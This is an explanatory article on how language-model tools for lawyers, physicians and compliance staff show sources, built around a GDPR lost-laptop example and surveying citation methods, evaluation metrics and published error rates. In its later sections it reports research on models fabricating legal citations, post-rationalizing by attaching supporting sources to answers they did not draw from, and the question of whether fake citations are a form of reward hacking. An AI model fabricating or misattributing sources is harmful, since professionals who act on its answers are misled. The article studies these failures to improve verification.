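# Source citations, prompt attribution and over-reliance in language-model tools for professionals

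## What the interface shows and what a user wants to know from it

Source citation and prompt attribution are two ways language-model tools can show users where an answer came from. A source citation links a statement in the answer to a document or passage that is meant to support it. Prompt attribution scores each part of the model's input by how much the output depended on it. Tools for lawyers, physicians and compliance staff often have one or both, along with highlighted passages and explanations written by the model. These features are meant to let professionals check an answer before acting on it. Whether they succeed depends on how accurate the display is and what people do after seeing it.

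### A lost laptop

A compliance officer at a company in the European Union learns that an employee has left a laptop on a train, with customer records on it. The officer asks the company's AI assistant whether the company must report the loss to the data protection authority, and by when. The software passes the question to a language model together with three pieces of text, which make up the context:

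- Article 33(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. In the text that GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* reproduces, an organisation must notify the authority of a personal data breach "without undue delay and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" after learning of it. The duty falls away if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.
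- Article 34(1), on telling the people whose data the breach affects. It applies only where the risk to them is likely to be high, and it sets no deadline in hours.
- A clause of the company's incident policy: "The data protection team reports every personal data breach to the authority within 72 hours." The clause restates the deadline and leaves out the exception.

The assistant answers: "Yes. You must report the loss to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it."

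A lost laptop falls under these rules. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* lists a lost storage medium among the standard examples of a breach, because the company loses access to the data. If a stranger can read the disk, it is also a breach of confidentiality. The "yes" is less certain than the deadline. If the disk has strong encryption and the company holds a backup, the exception in Article 33(1) may well apply, but the context doesn't contain enough information to tell.

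The 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches is still the law in December 2026, but may not be for much longer. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to a European Parliament summary, the main changes to breach reporting are a 96-hour deadline and a threshold focused on higher-risk incidents. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks could start only once the Parliament had its own position. On 19 November, a coalition of campaign groups was still appealing to legislators not to give up citizens' rights in the package (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

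### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software joins its standing instructions, the three passages and the officer's question into one sequence, the prompt. From that sequence the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability of the whole answer is

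$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each factor depends on the text so far and on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training on a very large body of text. The GDPR has been public since 2016, so a current model would probably produce "72 hours" even without any passages in the prompt. When the prompt includes the passages, the model combines them with what its parameters encode and outputs the token "72" without a label tracing it to the regulation, the policy or the training data. A tool that displays an origin has to determine it in a separate step.

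Tools usually add the passages to the prompt through retrieval-augmented generation. Before the model runs, software searches a document collection, in this case EU legislation and the company's own policies, and adds the passages that best match the question. These passages give the model text that its training did not include, such as an internal policy or last month's amendment, and give the tool sources to cite. However, the model may not use them in its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that citations make statements easier to verify but do not necessarily prevent fabricated ones.

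### Four displays of the same answer

With source citation, the officer sees a small numeral after the sentence, and clicking it opens Article 33(1). The officer still has to find the relevant words and compare them with the answer.

A highlighted clause saves some of that work. When the officer opens the article, "not later than 72 hours" is marked in yellow. But the exception for low-risk breaches comes at the end of the same sentence and is not highlighted, so an officer who reads only the marked words will confirm the deadline and miss the condition on which the "yes" depends.

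Scores over the prompt look different. The software divides the input into units, the pieces that each receive one score, and displays the scores as shading or as a list. For the laptop question the list might look like this, with numbers invented for illustration:

| Unit of the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Article 33(1) | 0.21 |
| Article 34(1) | 0.02 |
| Incident policy, reporting clause | 0.58 |
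| The officer's question | 0.19 |

Based on these figures, the answer depended mostly on the company's policy, although the citation is to the regulation. Both displays can be accurate because they show different things.

The last kind of display is an explanation in the model's own words: "A lost laptop with customer records is a personal data breach. Article 33(1) requires notification within 72 hours, so the company must report it." The model generates this text token by token, as it does the answer, and the explanation can contain the same mistakes. This one also omits the exception. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) notes that such an explanation describes why the answer is correct, which is not necessarily why the model gave it.

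### Support and origin

The officer may want to know whether the answer is supported or what made the model give it. In ordinary speech, "where the answer came from" can mean either, and the technical literature uses "attribution" for both. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) proposed separate names. A corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports the output, while a contributive attribution identifies a source that influenced what the model wrote.

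Their framework puts both into one form. Take a piece of the answer $z$, read together with the question, and a source $s$ from some collection $D$. An evaluator $v(z, s)$ returns a number for the pair, and the attributions are all the pairs that reach a cutoff $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{A} = \{(z, s) \mid z \in Z,\ s \in D,\ v(z, s) \geq \alpha\}.$$

Here $Z$ is the set of pieces that need a source. Most of the difference between the two kinds of attribution lies in $v$.

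A corroborative evaluator compares content and returns 1 or 0. Worledge and colleagues list three common versions. Exact match requires the words of $z$ to occur in the source. "72 hours" passes that test against Article 33(1), the policy, and a courier's delivery terms if they are in the collection. Valid paraphrase requires $z$ to restate something in the source without changing the conditions under which it is true. Textual entailment requires $z$ to follow from the source. Only part of the laptop answer passes this last test. The 72-hour limit follows from Article 33(1), but "you must report the loss" follows only with the extra premise that the breach carries a risk. Checking the sentence as a whole would hide this difference, which is a reason to let $z$ be smaller than a sentence, as the framework does.

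A contributive evaluator needs a counterfactual, which Worledge and colleagues define for training documents as how different the output would be if the model had been trained without document $s$. They leave passages in the prompt largely to future work, but we can also ask whether the assistant would have answered differently if the policy clause had been missing from the context. Prompt attribution is meant to answer this, but someone has to decide what counts as a different answer. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If removing a document changes the reply to "3,475,000 meters", the meaning is the same and, on one of their definitions, the document did not contribute. By that standard, a policy clause had no effect if removing it changes "72 hours" to "three days", but it did have one if the answer becomes "without undue delay".

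Anyone who builds or audits such a tool can check corroboration with only the sentence and the source, because Article 33(1) would support the sentence equally well if a different model had written it. Contribution is specific to one model and one prompt, so finding it requires running that model again or looking inside it.

Citations and highlights help the officer judge whether the sources support an answer, and scores over the prompt help the officer judge which parts of the prompt led to it. The model-written explanation is an argument for the answer, even though it reads like an account of how the model reached it, so the officer has to check it as an argument.

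A citation can support a model's answer even if the model did not use the cited document. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "What is the capital of Germany?" with "Berlin" and cites a document containing that fact. The model may have used the document, or it may have produced "Berlin" from its parameters and then attached a supporting document, which they call post-rationalization. The citation is correct in both cases, and the user sees the same screen. A citation is faithful only if the model used the cited passage, and establishing that requires tests on the model itself.

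In the laptop case, suppose the model took "72 hours" from the incident policy but cited Article 33(1). This does no harm today, because the regulation supports the deadline. Then suppose the 96-hour amendment becomes law, and an administrator updates the regulation in the document collection but forgets the policy. A model that drew on the regulation would now answer "96 hours", while one that drew on the policy would still answer "72 hours" and cite an article that no longer contains that figure. Checking the citation before the amendment could not have shown which source the model was using. Reporting a day early would do the company little harm, but if the amendment had shortened the deadline, the same fault would make the company report late.

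A passage can also shape an answer that it does not support. Article 34(1) contains the phrase "high risk". If the model carried that phrase over and told the officer to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches, Article 34(1) should receive a high attribution score, but the statement would be wrong under the law in force. A user who took the score as evidence of support would be misled, even though the score accurately reflected the passage's influence on the answer.

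An officer with a form to file mostly needs to know whether the source supports the answer. The people who maintain the tool need to know what led the model to produce that answer, because a failed citation check alone gives them little idea of what to repair. Worledge and colleagues point out that citation methods in general can expose a false statement without explaining why the model produced it.

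### Trust and reliance

Even an accurate display may not improve the officer's decisions. Human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, distinguishes trust in a tool from reliance on it. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the rules on AI in New York's courts, uses that field's definitions: trust is an attitude towards a tool, and reliance is acting on its output. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by checking whether the user adopted the tool's answer. Neither determines the other. An officer may distrust the assistant but follow it because the deadline is close, or think highly of it but still look up the article because a mistake would be serious.

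Over-reliance means adopting an answer that is wrong. Appropriate reliance means adopting the tool's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones, case by case. Williams observes that measuring appropriate reliance requires two rates: how often users accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Some researchers use a related pair of ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), that also account for what the user thought before seeing the tool's answer.

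A single rate can mislead. In an invented example, an assistant answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly. The officer cannot tell good answers from bad, adopts 70 per cent of each, and looks up the rest in the regulation without error. That leaves 14 wrong decisions. The vendor then adds citations, which the officer never opens. They make the tool look more careful, so the officer adopts 90 per cent of right and wrong answers alike, and the number of wrong decisions rises to 18. A questionnaire would record more trust, a usage log would record more reliance, and the officer would save time, but the decisions would be worse. For the citations to improve decisions, the officer would have to reject a larger share of the wrong answers without rejecting many more of the right ones.

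Real users do behave somewhat like this, though the effect depends on the feature. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions and prepared model responses, some of them incorrect. Participants were more confident in their own answers when the response included an explanation, clickable sources or both. Explanations increased reliance on correct and incorrect responses alike. Sources increased reliance on correct responses, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that people who do not engage closely with an explanation may judge it by its fluency or by superficial signs of expertise. Sources carry a similar risk, since a user can take a link as a sign of credibility and never open it.

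Some errors cannot be detected from any of the four displays. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, which are present in the output, from errors of omission, which are not. Article 33(5) of the GDPR requires an organisation to document every personal data breach, including those it need not report. That paragraph was not in the assistant's context, and the answer does not mention it. The officer could check every citation, highlight and score without learning that the company must also keep a record of the breach.

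## Attaching sources to an answer and highlighting the clause

To show sources for the laptop answer, a tool has to split the regulation into pieces, find the relevant ones, generate the answer, link each statement to a piece and mark the words on screen. Mistakes in early steps affect later ones. For example, if the tool separates an exception from its rule when it splits the regulation, the highlighter may have no exception to mark.

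### Splitting the regulation

The simplest method cuts a document at a fixed length, for example every 300 words. It works on any text, but it can cut Article 33(1) just before the word "unless". Cutting at sentences keeps that rule and its exception together but works poorly on lists. Article 33(3) opens with "The notification referred to in paragraph 1 shall at least" and continues with four lettered items. Item (c) on its own reads "describe the likely consequences of the personal data breach", which doesn't show who must do so or where. Cutting legislation at its numbered paragraphs and lettered items works better, provided the opening words are stored with each item. This takes more work, because publishers format their numbering differently and someone has to check the result.

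Each piece also needs labels for the law, the article and paragraph, the jurisdiction, and the dates the text is in force. The UK has its own version of Article 33, which Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 33 GDPR Notification of a personal data breach to the Commissioner* reproduces. Its first paragraph is nearly identical to the EU's, except that breach reports go to the UK's Commissioner, so a search on wording alone could easily return the wrong jurisdiction's law.

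Drafts such as those of the Digital Omnibus cause similar trouble, and they also differ from one another. For example, the Council replaced the proposed single EU-level entry point for reports with one in each member state, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). If the collection includes drafts, the software should filter them out before it searches for the law in force.

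### Finding the clause and what it depends on

Keyword search ranks pieces by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. It is good at finding "Article 33", but the officer asked about a lost laptop, and neither word occurs in that article. Vector search uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can connect "lost laptop" with "personal data breach", but can also return a neighbouring provision on a similar theme. Many tools run both searches and merge the results.

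Neither kind of search follows a cross-reference, so a search that finds a rule on breach notification can miss the definition of "personal data breach" in Article 4(12) or the rule in Article 55 on which authority is competent. It can also miss exceptions. Article 34(1) requires a company to tell customers about a high-risk breach, but Article 34(3) lifts that duty if, for example, encryption made the data unintelligible. A search for "must we tell our customers?" may return only the duty. To prevent this, the software can record such links when it splits the text and fetch the linked pieces with each result. This makes the prompt longer and adds passages that the model could misapply.

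These problems show up in tests of current assistants. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight assistants in two modes, for a total of 16 runs, on 110 questions about the EU's AI Act. In the simpler mode, GPT-5.5 with basic retrieval found 98.5 per cent of the expected articles and annexes, but 90.5 per cent when the paragraph also had to be right. For an older assistant with built-in web search, the figure fell from 83.0 to 53.6 per cent. On a question about the meaning of "testing data", ten of the 16 runs missed the definition in Article 3. GPT-5.5 with retrieval cited paragraphs of Articles 9 and 10 instead.

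On a question about a transparency duty and its exceptions, all 16 runs missed at least one expected paragraph. The answer key is open to dispute because it lists Article 50(4) for the exceptions, although Article 50(1) also contains some. The benchmark also uses the law as of 1 May 2026, but an amending act entered into force on 27 July, during testing, so an assistant with live web search could have found newer law than the answer key contains.

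Good retrieval may matter more than the method of attaching citations. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, tested both with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. When the model wrote its own citations for a set of factual claims, adding retrieval raised the citations' correctness score from 27 to 77 per cent.

### Markers written by the model

In the most direct design, the software numbers the retrieved passages and the prompt instructs the model to write the matching number after each statement, so the model generates the answer and citations in one pass. *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that the result depends on how precisely the model follows the format set in the prompt. Software can easily reject a number that isn't on the list, but this check doesn't catch a number that points to the wrong passage on the list.

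Developers can train a model to choose better numbers. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, did so using the model's own probabilities instead of human labels. Let $C$ be the context, $r$ a statement in the answer and $E$ the sentences it cites. Their method compares the probability of the same statement with the full context, without the cited sentences, and with only the cited sentences:

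$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E), \qquad \text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C).$$

A large drop means the model needed the cited sentences. A hold near or above zero means those sentences were enough. In the sum, the full-context term cancels:

$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

For the statement that the company must report within 72 hours, the figures might look like this, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

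| Cited text | Probability with only this text | Probability without it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 33(1) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Policy clause | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.10 |

Article 33(1) scores low on its own because the policy clause still supplies the deadline when the article is removed. The reward also shrinks when the model can produce the answer from training alone. If the probability without either passage were 0.85 instead of 0.30, the reward for citing both would be only 0.06, even though both support the deadline.

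Chuang and colleagues started from an eight-billion-parameter model that others had already trained to cite sentence numbers. For each statement, they sampled ten candidate citations and kept the one with the highest reward. This raised the average citation F1 score from 73.8 to 77.5 on a benchmark of questions about long documents. F1 combines how fully the citations support the statements with the share of cited passages that are relevant, as judged by GPT-4o. They then trained the model to prefer the improved citations to its original ones, which brought the score to 77.9 without the extra sampling. Combining the training with the sampling gave 79.1. The training barely changed the correctness of the answers.

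Because the highest-scoring candidates tended to be slightly longer, training without a correction taught the model to cite more text instead of better text, and its citation precision on one dataset fell from 77.9 to 62.9. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected examples until the lengths matched.

The reward measures whether the model used a passage, while the benchmark measures whether the passage supports the statement. The improvement suggests that passages the model uses often support its statements too, at least on these documents. But the trained model doesn't repeat the removal test when it answers a new question, so the citation the officer sees hasn't been tested.

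### Sources matched to the finished answer

Software can instead wait for the complete answer and then look for a source for each statement. It can compare wording, ask a second model whether a passage supports the statement, or analyse signals inside the model that wrote the answer. This works with models not trained to cite and can supply sources for statements that would otherwise have none, but it adds a second round of computation. The method is also less common in research. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a 2025 survey, found that 18 per cent of the approaches using external evidence look for it after generation, while 58 per cent retrieve it beforehand.

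Matching by content finds a passage that supports the statement, whether or not the model used it, so the method itself allows post-rationalization. It may also pick the wrong kind of authority. The wording of the policy clause is closer to the laptop answer than that of Article 33(1), but only the article is law. A compliance tool therefore needs to rank legislation above company policy or show both.

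Saxena and colleagues recommend matching sources after the answer is written for high-stakes work, mainly because this finds more of the relevant sources. On the set of factual claims, the best method with model-written markers scored 94 per cent for correctness but included only 27 per cent of the expected citations. Matching afterwards scored 75 per cent for correctness and included 74 per cent of the expected citations. Human reviewers found full support for 78 per cent of answers with matched citations and 69 per cent of those with model-written ones. These figures come from a small 2024 model, so they are weak evidence about current models. The trade-off is still worth testing for, because an officer who sees few but accurate citations has to research the uncited statements without help.

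### Quotations that software can locate

A third design requires the model to quote the passage behind each statement, and ordinary code then searches the source for the quotation. This catches invented quotations without relying on another model's judgement. However, the answer is longer and takes more time to produce, and small copying differences can cause false alarms.

In one variation, the model doesn't copy the source text. Yeung's *Deterministic Quoting* describes a technique for healthcare software in which everything on a blue background is verbatim source text. Willison's *Deterministic Quoting* explains that the model chooses only which section to quote, while a conventional database lookup supplies the words. The model therefore can't alter a dose or a deadline inside the quotation, but it can still choose a misleading passage or make a mistake in the surrounding text.

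Model providers now offer similar features. Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes one for its Claude models. A developer sends the documents with the question and turns citations on. The software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, and the model outputs citations in a standard format. The software then converts these into the quoted text and its location, given as a character range in plain text or a page range in a PDF. Developers can also supply their own blocks, which the software doesn't split. For the GDPR, a block could be a numbered paragraph, or a lettered item with the words that introduce it.

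The system can cite only locations in the documents it received. In Anthropic's own tests, it found relevant passages more completely and accurately than prompts asking for quotations. It does not guarantee a citation for every statement, so the documentation advises developers to check for missing ones. A prompt asking only for JSON, a structured data format, may yield few citations or none, according to the same documentation. Scanned PDFs without extractable text can't be cited. A version date can go in a separate field that is passed to the model but can't be cited, so the interface has to print the date from the tool's own records.

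### Locating and highlighting the words

When the model writes the quotation itself, an exact search can reject a genuine quotation because of a line break or a curly quotation mark. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests clinical claims with verbatim quotes, therefore standardises capital letters, spaces, dashes and quotation marks before comparing. To highlight the result, the software also needs a map from the standardised text back to the original. It should search only within the cited piece, because "72 hours" appears in the regulation, the policy and the UK version.

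Legal quotations often leave out words in the middle. *GRACE* (2026), which built a set of questions on Canadian law, found that its model often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied. A simple search for the whole quotation would have classed these legitimate quotations as fabricated, so *GRACE* accepted a quotation if every fragment appeared verbatim in the act. It discarded questions whose citations matched only in part or not at all. *Verifiable by Construction* also requires the fragments to appear in their original order and ignores any shorter than ten characters.

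Even the stricter rule accepts "the controller shall … notify the personal data breach to the supervisory authority". Both fragments appear in the source in that order, but the quotation omits the exception. A successful match proves that the words are in the source, not that the quotation includes everything that matters.

Highlighting makes this worse if the software marks the words that best match the answer. The laptop answer omits the "unless" exception, so the software marks the deadline but not the exception.

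Encryption and a backup may not be enough to bring the lost laptop under the exception. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, discusses a stolen, encrypted USB key in *Personal data breaches* (2025). In that example, the exception also requires state-of-the-art encryption, a safe decryption key and data that can be restored in good time. If someone later compromises the decryption key, the company must report the breach after all. Under earlier draft guidance on lost laptops, the sensitivity of the data also mattered, according to National Law Review's *Does Company Need to Report Lost or Stolen Laptop Under GDPR*.

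A better highlight would cover the whole sentence and give the exception a second colour. In Article 33(1), the exception takes up the last 20 of 63 words. Software can find many exceptions by looking for words such as "unless", "except" and "subject to", and can use the stored links to find exceptions in other paragraphs. A page that is mostly coloured gives little guidance. A wider highlight also takes longer to read, but the extra reading is hard to avoid when a duty has conditions.

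### How working tools show sources

VentureBeat's *Mayo Clinic secret weapon against AI hallucinations* describes a system at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, in which the model first extracts information and then links every data point to its original source. The article reports that this removed nearly all retrieval-related hallucinations in non-diagnostic uses. The links help a physician check whether a lab value is in the record, but not whether it matters for the patient.

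Compliance assistants differ in how many references they give, and a shorter list leaves the officer less to open. In the test by Virgolin and colleagues, every assistant had to return a list of articles and annexes with its answer. One measure penalised references beyond the expected ones, and an assistant that gave one surplus reference for each expected one would score 50. Pharos Labs' assistant scored 83.4 per cent in the simpler mode, compared with 53.2 for GPT-5.5 with basic retrieval, and found almost as many of the expected articles. Overall, only two of the five purpose-built assistants consistently beat the general-purpose ones.

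General assistants show references in many ways. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, collected 1,517 references in the first week of July 2025 by asking nine assistants 30 questions each, an average of 5.6 references per answer. All nine placed references within the text, six also used a sidebar and five a footer. Eight offered clickable links, and seven showed a preview when the user hovered over a reference.

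Ouyang and Narechania scored each source out of 20 for how current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective it was. ChatGPT and Claude averaged 15.48, and Hunyuan-TurboS came last with 11.65. Claude gave ten references in every repeated run, while DeepSeek averaged 2.1. The scores measure source quality, so a reputable page on the right topic can score well without supporting the sentence that cites it.

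They also watched 12 undergraduates use the assistants and judge the accuracy of the answers. In every system, participants hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, where they hovered over about 22 per cent and clicked on about 12 per cent. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The study had few students and used general-knowledge questions, and the assistants have since changed, so the results are not a sound basis for predicting what a compliance officer would do. They do show that links and previews can go mostly unused when an interface offers them.

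### Matching an answer to training text

All the methods described so far link an answer to documents that the tool can search. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches a model's training data instead. It works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

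OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data. To do this quickly, it uses an index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so it can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. Many matches are commonplace, so the system multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which are usually long or contain rare words. It keeps one stretch for every 20 tokens in the answer, rounded up. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, merges overlaps and ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and answer. In tests with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search and retrieval took 4.46 seconds.

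For the laptop answer, such a system might highlight "within 72 hours of becoming aware of it" and list several law firms' web pages. The officer could read these pages, but they may be outdated or concern another country. They also don't show why the model produced the phrase. The model learned from billions of documents, many of which may give the same deadline in other words. If the developers had left one matching page out of the training data, the model would probably still answer "72 hours". Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it.

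A document can also influence an answer without matching it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token snippets, which rarely contained a renamed item. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke the matches into short fragments common to many files, and the true source no longer ranked first. A paraphrase of Article 33(1) would break up a match in the same way.

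## Checking whether a source supports the claim and whether the model used it

A reader can check whether a citation is correct by comparing the answer with the source, but checking whether it is faithful, meaning that the model used the source, requires experiments on the model. Researchers have measured correctness far more often, so most published error rates don't cover faithfulness.

### Splitting the answer into claims

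Suppose the assistant gives the compliance officer a longer answer to the laptop question:

1. You must report the loss to the data protection authority. (Cites Article 33(1).)
2. Where feasible, the deadline for a report is 72 hours after you become aware of the loss. (Cites Articles 33(1) and 34(1).)
3. The regulation and the company's policy both set a limit of 72 hours. (Cites Article 33(1) and the policy clause.)
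4. The company must also keep its own record of the breach. (No source.)

Claims 1 and 2 were a single sentence in the original answer, but Article 33(1) fully supports only the second. When a sentence has several citations, each one also needs to be checked against the part of the sentence it is cited for. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for scientific manuscripts, pairs each citation with that part and uses a model to rewrite unclear pronouns so that the claim makes sense on its own.

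Some citations are correct but useless. Wallat and colleagues describe a model that was asked how long a character in *The Choice* was in a coma. It attached citations to the word "novel" and to the title, which was already in the question, but not to the answer, three months. Averaging over all citations would hide that omission.

### Existence, validity and support

The checker then looks up each source. A failed lookup doesn't prove that the source is fake. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested models on US legal briefs, using the free database CourtListener. The database lacked 132 of the genuine citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 per cent of these as false, while GPT-5, which searched elsewhere more often, flagged 25.0 per cent. A tool should therefore report "not found" separately from "does not exist".

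CourtListener also has no information on whether a precedent is still good law. For legislation, software can check the date of the incident against the dates stored with each provision. If the 96-hour amendment becomes law, the old Article 33(1) will still exist and still support claim 2 word for word, so only the date check will catch the error.

A yes-or-no verdict on support doesn't show why a citation failed. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) uses four verdicts for medical claims: supported, refuted, no evidence, and ambiguous (when passages conflict). *Understanding before verifying* (2026) distinguishes sources that are unrelated to the claim, sources on a related topic that don't contain it, sources whose figures or meaning the claim misreports, and sources that contradict it. Citing Article 34(1) for the 72-hour deadline would be using a related source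 that doesn't contain the claim, while citing the current Article 33(1) for a 96-hour deadline would misreport a figure. The tool's maintainers would probably look for the causes of these two errors in different places.

### Citation precision and recall

The usual formulas come from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built to score cited answers automatically. Let $s_i$ be one of $n$ statements and $C_i$ the set of passages it cites. A judge $\phi(T, s)$ returns 1 if the text $T$ is enough to establish $s$, and 0 otherwise. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages, taken together, fully support:

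$$r_i = \begin{cases} \phi(C_i, s_i) & \text{if } C_i \neq \emptyset \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i.$$

Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if it cannot support the statement alone and the other citations can do so without it:

$$\text{irr}(c, s_i) = 1 \iff \phi(c, s_i) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ \phi(C_i \setminus \{c\}, s_i) = 1,$$

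$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{c \in C_i} r_i\,\bigl(1 - \text{irr}(c, s_i)\bigr)}{\sum_i |C_i|}.$$

A strict judge would score the four claims as follows:

| Claim | Supported | Citations | Citations that count | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Duty to report | 0 | 1 | 0 | Article 33(1) has an exception for low-risk breaches |
| 2. Deadline | 1 | 2 | 1 | Article 34(1) adds nothing |
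| 3. Same limit in both | 1 | 2 | 2 | Neither source is enough alone |
| 4. Internal record | 0 | 0 | 0 | No source |

Recall is 2/4, or 0.50, and precision is 3/5, or 0.60. A judge who overlooked the exception and accepted claim 1 would raise recall to 0.75 and precision to 0.80. Claim 4 is true under Article 33(5) but scores zero because recall measures only whether the cited sources support a claim.

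The formulas don't penalise redundant citations when each passage supports the statement on its own, because Gao and colleagues thought readers might welcome several sources for critical claims such as medical advice. Partial support is harder to score with a judge that returns only 0 or 1, so *MedCite* (2025) lets a citation receive partial credit for precision. In its example, the statement is that fruits like apples are rich in vitamin C, but the cited article mentions only oranges, strawberries and kiwis.

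An assistant can also get high citation scores without being useful. Gao and colleagues found that copying the top retrieved passage and citing it gives almost perfect citation scores, so they measured fluency and answer correctness as well. A vendor that publishes only citation scores has not shown that its assistant gives useful answers.

### Human and automatic judges

A human reviewer can consider context that an automatic judge does not receive. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), the reviewer saw the full answer, the cited reports with the relevant passage highlighted, and the reports that the system had retrieved but not cited. The reviewer rated the support as full, partial or absent, separately from whether the answer was correct. When support was weak, the reviewer also noted whether the system had misused a report, failed to retrieve a relevant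 one, or needed information that the patient's record didn't contain.

Experts do not always agree, however. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, asked three legal analysts whether citations supported the statements they were attached to. Only ten citations from court opinions and ten from briefs went to all three analysts, who agreed on nine of those from opinions and eight of those from briefs.

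Entailment models, which are trained to predict whether one text follows from another, are much cheaper. The one that Gao and colleagues used agreed with human judgements 85.1 per cent of the time on recall and 77.6 per cent on precision. Legal text is harder for these models. Verma notes that a legal claim may run over several clauses or rest on an analogy, and that a model may treat a shared topic as support.

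General language models can follow more detailed instructions, but they make the same mistake. Verma took real citations from US court opinions and briefs and either substituted an unrelated case or changed only the page number. The 14 model configurations caught 93 to 100 per cent of the wrong cases, but 37 to 61 per cent of the wrong page numbers in court opinions and 52 to 83 per cent in briefs. In the laptop answer, the corresponding error would be citing the wrong paragraph of Article 33.

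In about two-thirds of GPT-5's misses, its explanation referred to supporting words that were not on the cited page. In 92 per cent of the misses where the statement included a quotation, the quoted text was absent from the page. Ordinary code can detect a missing quotation, so a checker should search for the quoted text before calling a model.

When prompted to check the page more carefully, the models caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. For GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, the share of wrong pages it detected in court opinions rose from 59.8 to 73.2 per cent, and the share of valid citations it wrongly flagged rose from 13.1 to 19.5 per cent. At these rates, if five of 100 citations had the wrong page, the model would catch three and wrongly flag about 12 with the original prompt. With the stricter prompt, it would catch about four and wrongly flag about 19. A reviewer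 who gets that many false alarms may start to ignore the flags.

Model judges do better when experts have written down what to look for. Virgolin and colleagues gave their judge up to five criteria for each question on the EU's AI Act, and a human reviewer agreed with all 50 sampled verdicts. The judge had been inconsistent across three runs in two of those cases, so the agreement could have been 48 out of 50. However, the criteria were for judging answers, and judging whether a passage supports a claim is a more open task.

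### Error rates in law and regulation

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial legal research tools that search a case-law database before answering. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, gives the hallucination rate in that test as 17 to 33 per cent, so access to a database did not remove the problem. This is the best-known figure for legal tools, but it is now mainly of historical interest.

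General chat models without such a database have improved unevenly. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight successive default models of the free ChatGPT service and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25 per cent of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were to cases that did not exist or had a different name. The rate fell to 1.23 per cent for mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These figures understate the share of faulty citations because they don't count real cases that fail to support the statement.

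The prompt can add to the problem. Naboulsi compared open-weight models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the trained assistants but not in most of the untrained models, and the change was 47.8 percentage points greater in the assistants. A request for a longer answer did not explain the whole effect. A company that instructs its assistant to cite something for every statement should also let it answer that it has no source.

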